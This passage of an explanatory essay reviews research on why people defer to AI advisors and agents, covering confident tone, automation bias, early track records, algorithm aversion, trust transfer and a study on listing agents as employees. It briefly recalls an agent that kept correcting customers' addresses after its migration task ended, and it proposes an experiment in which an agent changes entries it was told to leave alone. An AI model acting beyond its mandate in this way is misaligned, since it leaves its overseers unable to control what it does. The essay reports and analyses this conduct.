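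Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy found in 2012 that highly confident people gained higher status whether or not their ability justified it. Others were unlikely to discover their real ability in those experiments, and overconfident people might have lost their status if they had. But in three later studies, group members still viewed overconfident people positively after learning their real ability.

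Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), that an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment with two witnesses to a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about whether it is justified.

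Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied when confidence helps an advisor and when it backfires. Participants, over 90 percent of them students, estimated people's weight from head-and-shoulders photographs and could revise each estimate after seeing an advisor's. They believed the advisor had seen a full-body picture, so they had good reason to listen. Some of the fictional advisors were about 95 percent confident and others about 30 percent. In the second study (377 participants), each advisor was right about all five photographs or wrong about all five.

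When participants learned nothing about the advisors' accuracy, the weight of advice was 0.93 for confident advisors and 0.60 for unconfident ones. It was almost the same whether the advice was right (0.77) or wrong (0.79). When participants learned after each photograph how close the advisor had been, confidence made no significant difference to the weight of advice, and they rated the confident but wrong advisors lowest.

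A third group could give up one ticket in a prize lottery to get feedback on the advisor. Among those with an unconfident advisor, 53 percent did so at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident advisor. So confidence made people rely more on the advice and made them less likely to check whether it was good. An employee who has to open another system to verify an agent's answer faces a similar small obstacle.

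Participants relied on confident advisors more than their ratings of them suggested. Without feedback, they rated confident advisors only slightly more credible than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20 on a five-point scale). When participants could see that confident advisors were right, the rating was 4.41. Yet participants moved about as far toward an accurate, confident advisor in both cases, with weights of 0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it. Employees who say in a survey that they are wary of an agent may therefore still follow most of its recommendations.

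Exposure did not end an advisor's influence either. In the first study, with 184 participants, people who had just seen an advisor get five photographs wrong in a row still had an average weight of advice of 0.54 on the next five. (Sah and colleagues measured the size of each move and not its direction, so anyone who moved away from a discredited advisor would push this figure up.)

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappears when the situation itself is highly certain. A reflective employee may therefore be warier of an agent that is sure about next year's sales than of one that is sure about last year's.

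### Stated certainty and length

Kim and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how people respond to uncertainty stated by a language model. Participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

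In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied stated certainty and length independently. They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research volunteers, and asked them how likely a model's answers to quiz questions were to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now outdated. In the experiment that varied the wording, 179 of the volunteers saw answers in nine styles, which combined a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34.

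Volunteers' confidence ratings rose with each step in an answer's stated certainty, and the evidence for this was very strong with all three models. Ratings were also higher for answers with long explanations than for those with short ones, and lowest for answers with no explanation. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25, meaning that the results were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not. The Bayes factor does not measure the size of the effect.

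The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, volunteers who had read long explanations had a 54 percent chance of rating the right one higher, compared with 57 percent for volunteers who had seen no explanation. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the gap between the two groups is small enough to be noise.

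Both manipulations changed more than length or tone. Long explanations contain more reasons as well as more words, and the instruction to sound unsure also changed the content of some explanations, for instance by adding that further research might be needed. The versions with no explanation come closest to isolating tone, because they contain only the answer and a statement of how sure the model is.

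A model can often estimate which of its answers are doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues measured this from the probability that each model assigned to its own answer. Given a right answer and a wrong one, these probabilities identified the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time, while volunteers who read the models' default explanations did so 59 or 60 percent of the time. Most of the models' useful information about which answers to doubt therefore never reached the reader.

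Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at trials in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal probability. On those trials volunteers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve because they rarely knew a better answer. Across those experiments they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33 percent of cases and the model would have been right in 39 percent, so deferring was reasonable for them. An employee who suspects that an agent is wrong, however, can usually ask somebody who knows.

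Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly. An agent doing routine work today would be wrong far less often. The choice of questions may therefore partly explain why people overestimated the models. It does not explain the effects of certainty and length, because each question appeared about equally often in every style.

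### Citations, polish and disclaimers

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes controlled studies in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though the support was weak. The difference probably depends on whether anybody opens the source. If nobody does, a citation raises trust much as a confident tone does, without helping anyone check the answer.

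Fluency is the hardest of these cues to isolate because a fluent answer may also be long and confident. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users mistook ChatGPT's fluent style for a sign of accuracy. A clean test would make the same answer clumsier without making it shorter or less confident. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes earlier work in which people noticed whether a model's answers were consistent but were less sensitive to whether they were correct. Such readers would tend to trust a fluent, consistent answer even if it were wrong throughout.

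General warnings work differently from doubt about a particular answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared several ways of warning people about the risks of using language models for health information. The warnings lowered people's trust and their stated willingness to follow AI advice, but did not make them more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. That confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with a warning and 3.97 without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

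A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help people decide which answers to check. This may partly explain why the disclaimer under the agent's forum post at Meta didn't prevent the incident, although nobody has published an account of how the employee read it.

### Adopting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. The paper distinguishes this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps thinking about the problem.

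Participants in one study solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. Both came with a short, confident explanation.

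In the first study, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. Those without a chatbot got 45.8 percent right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 percent when it was set to answer incorrectly. Overall, those with a chatbot were more confident in their answers (77 percent against 65 percent), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

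The second study limited some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some participants 20 cents per correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot accepted its answer.

| | Followed a correct answer | Followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
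| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's harm, since many of those people would have fallen for the tempting answer without any help. A fairer measure is accuracy, which fell from 45.8 percent when people worked alone to 31.5 percent with a faulty chatbot, a loss of 14.3 points. Participants consulted the faulty chatbot on only 52.8 percent of puzzles, so if merely having it available did no harm, consulting it lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points. On this estimate, roughly a third of the wrong answers they took from the chatbot replaced answers they would have gotten right.

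That is still a large effect, and it persisted when people had a reason to be careful. Payment and feedback together more than doubled how often people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0 to 42.3 percent, but most still accepted them. The same participants received both, so the study cannot show which of the two helped. Feedback may have mattered more, since 20 cents is a small incentive and feedback also made the difference in Sah and colleagues' experiments with human advisors.

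The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but there was no reliable evidence that it made them less selective about which of the chatbot's answers to follow. This is only weak evidence against Aghion and Tirole's account of busy bosses, because an overloaded manager faces a different problem from someone with 30 seconds for one puzzle. But it suggests that giving reviewers a few more seconds per approval prompt would not help much by itself.

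In the first two studies, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. People with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them in the first study, but the second found no such relationship.

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers matched the chatbot's, which doesn't show how carefully people scrutinized those answers. Someone might have thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. The experiments show that people often adopt confident wrong answers, but not how much the confidence contributes, because the chatbot's wrong answers were always confident. Researchers could measure the effect of confidence by making the chatbot sometimes hesitant.

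People can also like an AI system's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with a language model or another person about how to allocate a charitable donation, or received no advice. They preferred the model, but their final donations did not differ among the three groups. The advice was similar: among advisors who suggested an amount, models suggested £36.70 on average and humans £35.90. How much to donate depends heavily on a person's own values. An agent will probably gain authority more easily over questions with a correct answer that the person may not know, such as the solution to a puzzle or whether two invoices match.

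### Volunteers and professionals

None of the experiments with confident or hesitant advisors described so far tested professionals making decisions in their own jobs. Price and Stone used college students, and Sah and colleagues mostly did too. Steyvers and colleagues used online volunteers without specialist knowledge. Shaw and Nave ran their first study in a university laboratory, their second with both laboratory and online participants, and their third with online volunteers.

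Professionals might defer less than the volunteers who answered quiz questions, because they can often see that a confident answer is wrong, which most of the volunteers could not. But agents are most useful for work that their users do not know well or have no time to do, and there a professional may be in much the same position as a volunteer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who supervised coding agents. The developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experts rely on AI too much especially when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as when a developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. That research is evidence that professionals use shortcuts, but it did not vary how the agent sounded.

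A company could cheaply test how tone affects its own staff. It could have an agent give everyone the same answers, including a few harmless planted errors, and randomly vary how certain each answer sounds. Counting the errors staff caught would show whether a confident tone made them miss more. Recording how often they opened the underlying documents would show whether they also checked less, as the students in Sah and colleagues' study did.

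## Experiments on a good early record

After a few weeks with an agent, people can judge it by its record as well as its tone, which should help. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, confident advisors lost most of their advantage once participants could see how accurate each advisor was. But an agent's record in its first weeks is short and usually covers the easiest work.

### What 20 successes are worth

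Suppose an agent matches its first 20 invoices to the right purchase orders. One standard way to estimate how good it is starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely (a "uniform prior") and then updates on the results. In effect, this adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (tasks + 2)

For 20 successes in 20 tries, the estimate is 21/22, or 95.5 percent. The true rate could be much lower. After n straight successes, the probability that it is below x is x^(n+1). Setting x^21 equal to 0.05 gives x = 0.867, so there is a 5 percent chance that the agent gets fewer than 87 percent of such invoices right.

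| Straight successes | Estimated success rate | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.7% | 76.2% |
| 20 | 95.5% | 86.7% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 99.0% |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent at the same confidence level takes 298 straight successes, or about 470 tasks if the agent makes one mistake. At 20 invoices a week, 298 invoices would take 15 weeks, and most people would make up their minds long before then. An agent that gets one invoice in ten wrong still has a 12 percent chance of a perfect first 20, so a company that gives it to eight teams should expect about one of them to see no errors in the first 20 and be very impressed.

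The calculation assumes that staff notice every failure. If they notice only half, 20 apparent successes support a lower bound of about 73 percent instead of 87.

It also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. Companies sensibly start an agent on easy work, perhaps one-line invoices from regular suppliers. An agent that handles those well is probably also better than average at disputed invoices in foreign currencies, but 20 easy invoices can't show how much better. If success on the easy ones revealed nothing about the disputed ones, the estimate for the disputed ones would still be 50 percent, with a lower bound of 5 percent, which is too pessimistic.

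People can at least assume that a human colleague who settles disputed accounts can also match a simple invoice. But AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier" (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026). *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar mistake at a larger scale, in which practitioners expect strong benchmark results to carry over to work that nobody has tested.

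### Following an aid that is usually right

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the classic test of automation bias, compared people who had a computer monitoring their instruments during a simulated flight with people who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short trials on a desktop simulator, steering with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Over the eight trials, 100 events called for attention, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

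The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 3 percent. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 on average, and those without it to 83.7. A manager comparing total scores would rightly keep the aid. Students who had it made different mistakes from those who didn't, in the cases where a person most needed to step in.

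These students underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges tended to make more errors. This feeling resembles Barnard's clerk passing a decision to the organization. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that making a second crew member responsible for monitoring as well did not reduce errors.

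Professional pilots did no better in a related study. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false engine fire alert. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterward, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

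Neither experiment compared the aid with a less reliable one, and the students heard from the start that theirs was highly reliable. So the results show how people behave with an aid that is usually right, but not how much of that behavior comes from watching it succeed.

The usual explanation is complacency: people monitor a system less than they should because it normally works. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, checking is less useful as the work being checked improves. One check in 17 finds an error when an aid is right 94 percent of the time, compared with one in a thousand when it is right 99.9 percent of the time. A reviewer who has stopped checking also has nearly the same experience as one who checks and finds nothing, at least until something goes wrong.

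In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), the first irony is that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Automation takes over the easy parts of the job and leaves people the parts designers could not automate. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and that unused skills fade.

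Suppose the invoice agent handles 95 of every 100 invoices and passes the five strangest to a clerk, who is also supposed to notice any mistakes in the other 95. The clerk may not have looked closely at an ordinary invoice for weeks. As the agent improves, its mistakes become rarer and harder for the clerk to catch.

### When the mistakes come first

If an agent's ability never changes, the order of its successes and failures shouldn't affect anyone's final estimate of that ability. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether it does. They showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the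 analysis had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest knew little about it. Participants rated their trust in the classifier after every five photographs.

The order of correct and wrong labels affected trust only among participants who knew about insects. Those who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as mistakes appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first started with low trust and mostly kept it low, even though the session ended with 19 correct labels in a row. Of the 27 experienced participants who saw the wrong labels first, eight said their trust rose slightly, 11 distrusted the classifier throughout, and five said their trust fell while the classifier was getting better. One noticed the improvement but had found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

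The novices trusted the classifier and overestimated its accuracy whichever order they saw, probably because they couldn't recognize its mistakes. Almost any agent will seem to have a good early record to people who can't tell when it is wrong.

Participants who could judge the labels adjusted when the evidence changed, so a good start did limited damage, though the effects of a bad start lasted longer. But the classifier's mistakes were hard to miss, because it was wrong more than half the time and the mistakes came in one unbroken block. An agent that fails once in 50 tasks gives people much less evidence to respond to. Participants also had nothing at stake and only rated their trust.

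The severity of mistakes can matter as well as their timing. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of people working with a robot, found that a severe failure reduced trust more when the previous failure had been mild. Participants' trust reflected earlier events, whereas their ratings of the robot's intelligence mostly reflected the latest trial. People might therefore lose a lot of trust in an agent whose only known mistakes are typos the first time it deletes a file, although they may still consider it clever.

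### Doctors and wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, came closer to testing how a good early record affects professionals. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which served to establish the system's credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

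| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct, and experience made a large difference only when it was wrong. A hospital whose system is nearly always right could therefore have little idea from its radiologists' results which of them would catch a mistake.

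Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed. Measuring that would take another group whose first ten suggestions included some mistakes. Sánchez also points out that the readings had no clinical consequences and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in real use. The high error rate could have made the radiologists warier than they would be at work, or the lack of consequences could have made them more careless.

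The absence of an alert can mislead professionals, as it did the students in the flight simulator. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The experiment was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with cases the AI got wrong.

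Studies of language models have found similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group that received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also didn't test whether good advice on earlier cases made doctors more likely to accept bad advice later.

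Doctors can also rely on a model too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians would have done better on these cases by copying its answers. The trial did not establish why they gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or asked the model the wrong questions.

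There is less evidence from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in areas such as diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans. This is fairly good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence against occasional deference, because accepting one bad suggestion in 50 visits would barely change the average.

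### When a mistake puts people off

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called people's reluctance to use algorithms that outperform humans "algorithm aversion". They found that people became especially averse to an algorithmic forecaster after watching it perform, even if they had seen it beat a human. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that people may begin with inflated expectations and doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. If so, a perfect early record could hurt an agent later by raising expectations that it can't meet.

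Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in 2019. People in their experiments were more likely to follow the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible if people tend to favor algorithms they haven't yet seen fail.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the task and on their own expertise. Castelo and colleagues (2019), as summarized in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that consumers discount algorithmic advice on tasks they consider subjective or uniquely human. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts. A 2020 review by Burton and colleagues identified five main causes of aversion, including false expectations, lack of control over the algorithm and lack of incentives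 to use it. But a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, cited in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), found that features of the system, such as its reliability, predicted trust better than features of the person or the setting.

Staff who are not accountants should therefore show little aversion to an agent that matches invoices, because the task seems objective and they will see few of its mistakes. Experienced managers should be much more averse to an agent that drafts performance reviews.

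In recent experiments with generative AI, people reacted to errors more mildly than the word "aversion" suggests. Anthis and colleagues had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

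In this experiment, a tool that works 90 percent of the time is worth 45 cents to someone who doesn't mind risk, and one that works half the time is worth 25 cents. Bids differed by only 6 cents between these two conditions, although the tool's value differed by 20. Participants wrote the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own instructions. Still, people who saw a good record bid more cautiously than the record justified, while people who saw a bad one bid about the right amount.

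Anthis and colleagues also expected that errors on the simplest diagrams would put people off more than errors on complex ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), however, participants rated an AI system lower for missing a person near the tracks, and about 12 points lower still if a human would easily have spotted that person. Ratings and bids measure different things, and people may call a mistake ridiculous without changing how much they use the system.

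*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how fast people change their beliefs about an AI assistant's accuracy. In the experiment, 240 American adults checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures with a simulated assistant, which was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on trips and 90 percent on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

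Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the standard calculation would have moved them. At that rate, somebody who starts at 50 percent for the invoice agent would reach about 73 percent after 20 straight successes, instead of 95.5 percent. A failure on the next invoice would then lower the estimate by about 2 points instead of 4.

This is compatible with people abandoning an algorithm after a mistake, because a small change in belief can lead to a large change in choice. If a manager considers the agent only slightly better than a junior colleague, a drop of 2 points could be enough for the manager to send all the invoices back to the colleague.

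The slow growth of trust also makes it less likely that people defer to an agent mainly because a good early record inflates their idea of its accuracy. If so, participants in these experiments should have overestimated the agent's accuracy after a run of successes. The students in the flight simulator underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong instructions. An early record may do more to convince people that checking is a waste of time than that the agent is always right. None of these experiments separated the two effects, though it would be easy to record both how accurate participants think an agent is and how often they check it.

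### From one task to the next

An agent with a good record on invoices gains authority nobody granted only if people start accepting its decisions about something else. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues is the closest test of whether trust spreads this way. Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with estimates about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Using the 3-point figure, someone who ended the picture questions at 90 percent would start the grammar task 18 points above someone who ended at 30 percent.

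Some of this could reflect temperament, because people who are optimistic about AI will give high estimates on every task. But the assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's starting estimate for the next, apparently through what they believed about the assistant after the first task. Temperament can't easily explain that, since the tasks came in random order.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. The participants were dealing with what looked like a single assistant, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. Carrying over 3 points in 10 could be a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing else about the assistant. It becomes a mistake if people keep the guess after seeing evidence about the new task. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found some sign of this mistake,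 as people expected an AI system's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people watched a robot succeed or fail at a household or driving task and then rated how far they would trust it with other tasks. Their trust changed most for tasks of the same kind, but it also changed somewhat for different ones. On this evidence, an agent that has done well with invoices would gain a little trust with hiring and more with expense claims. Expectation-states theory makes a similar prediction about rank in a group.

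Distrust of one system can spread to others. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. If a company's first agent fails badly, staff may be suspicious of the second, however good it is.

All of these experiments test whether people expect an AI system or a robot to be good at a new task. Researchers do not appear to have directly tested the separate question of whether people will let it do something that nobody authorized. The participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment had permission to use the assistant for all three tasks, so it could not exceed its mandate. *Assistant or Actor?*, a study of students using an AI agent, explains why the difference matters. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, its user has to judge whether it should have acted at all and whether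 it did the job correctly.

In the earlier example, an agent kept correcting customers' addresses after its migration task was over. A colleague who had watched the migration go smoothly would have good reason to expect the corrections to be accurate, but the smooth migration is no evidence that anyone had permitted them. The colleague might realize this and object, or might never ask about permission because the addresses were right.

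A simple experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could randomly give office workers an agent with either a clean or a patchy track record on an assigned task, then have the agent change an entry that its written instructions told it to leave alone. Half of these changes would be correct and half wrong. The researchers would count how many workers reversed or reported the change, and ask each worker whether it was accurate and whether the agent was allowed to make it. If a clean track record made workers more likely to leave even the wrong changes in place, that would be evidence that their deference had spread beyond the agent's mandate. If it affected only the correct changes, the workers would still be checking the agent's accuracy but would have stopped enforcing the limits on what it may do.

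## Experiments on job titles and organization charts

A company can give an agent a job title in an afternoon, weeks before the agent has built up a record. Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, heard two human resources executives recommend giving agents job titles at a conference in October 2025, according to The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). They said treating agents like real employees raised productivity and put their companies on the cutting edge.

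Wiles and three researchers from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) then surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, report that 31 percent of them have leaders who present AI as an employee or teammate. For 23 percent, the company lists AI agents on its organization chart or on a chart of who does which work. One manager's company calls its agent Kevin, and when something goes wrong people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?", according to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*

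The 23 percent is a share of managers, not of companies. Listing agents was more common at large companies, which employ more managers. The managers came from a commercial network of experts, and about 80 percent of them used a language model at least weekly. Among managers whose companies listed agents, 51 percent said the company presented AI as a teammate, but 76 percent said it presented AI as a tool.

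### Identical drafts by a tool, an AI employee or a person

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets.

Wiles and colleagues randomly varied what they told managers about the drafts. One group of managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them. Both employees had supposedly been on the team for six months, and both appeared on the department's organization chart.

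Across all 813 managers, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome.

The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines two others:

precision = real errors flagged / everything flagged

recall = real errors flagged / all real errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a budget contains 20 errors and a manager flags 12 items, 8 of which are real errors. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.40, and F1 is 0.50, close to the actual average of 0.48. Flagging every line would give perfect recall but very low precision, and therefore a low F1.

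Wiles and colleagues also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again. Almost everyone did when this was free, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a second review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the company's leadership.

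The table shows how the AI employee label changed each result compared with the AI tool label.

| | All managers | Company lists no agents | Company lists agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Requests for a second review, with tickets at stake | +2.6 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points |
| Accountability assigned to self | −1.7 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points |
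| Accountability assigned to the AI | +3.2 points | +1.7 points | +8.4 points |

The overall F1 result has a margin of error of about ±0.04, so a large average decline is unlikely. Some managers may not have noticed the label. When the researchers asked afterward who had written the drafts, about a quarter of the tool group and a tenth of the AI employee group answered incorrectly.

### Managers whose companies already list agents

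Among managers whose own companies list agents on a chart, however, average F1 was 0.44 under the tool label and 0.069 lower (16 percent) under the AI employee label. Recall fell from 0.37 to about 0.30. In a set of documents with 20 errors, these managers would catch about six instead of seven or eight. Precision also fell, so they were not just being more selective about what they flagged.

In the survey, 66 percent of managers at companies that list agents said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59 percent at other companies.

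Requests for a second review rose from 50 to 72 percent. In the March 2026 draft of the paper, asking for help was the right choice under the ticket rule for anyone who had caught fewer than half of the errors, and the average manager in this subgroup had caught well under half. The AI employee label made managers about 17 points more likely to choose correctly, perhaps partly because their own reviews had gotten worse. These results conflict with how the research has been described. Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, calls the increase "passing the buck" in an interview for Rogelberg's (2026) *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. Insights@Questrom, a Boston University business school site, says the research found more "unnecessary escalation".

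Second reviews could make up for the extra errors managers miss under the AI employee label. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37 percent of the errors the first one missed, and that careful and careless managers are equally likely to ask for a second review. Under the tool label, managers catch 37 percent of the errors and half of them ask for another review, so about 49 percent of the errors are caught in total. Under the AI employee label, managers catch 30 percent and 72 percent of them ask for another review, which also brings the total to about 49 percent. The documents would be equally good, but the company would pay for 44 percent more second reviews. If the second reviewer catches only 30 percent, like the first, the total under the AI employee label drops to 45 percent.

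The experiment had no second reviewers, so nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. A second reviewer who also believes that an AI employee wrote the draft and that a manager has already looked at it might catch even fewer errors.

The label also affected whom managers held accountable. Those in the subgroup assigned themselves 51 percent of the accountability under the tool label and about 42 percent under the AI employee label, while the AI's share rose from 19 to about 27 percent. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." A person will presumably still have to answer for the budget, because the company can't discipline the technology.

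### How far to trust the subgroup result

Managers in the subgroup were randomly assigned to read about either a tool or ALEX-3, so comparing the two groups is fair. Because the experiment did not randomize which companies list agents, it can't show that putting agents on a chart makes managers respond to the label.

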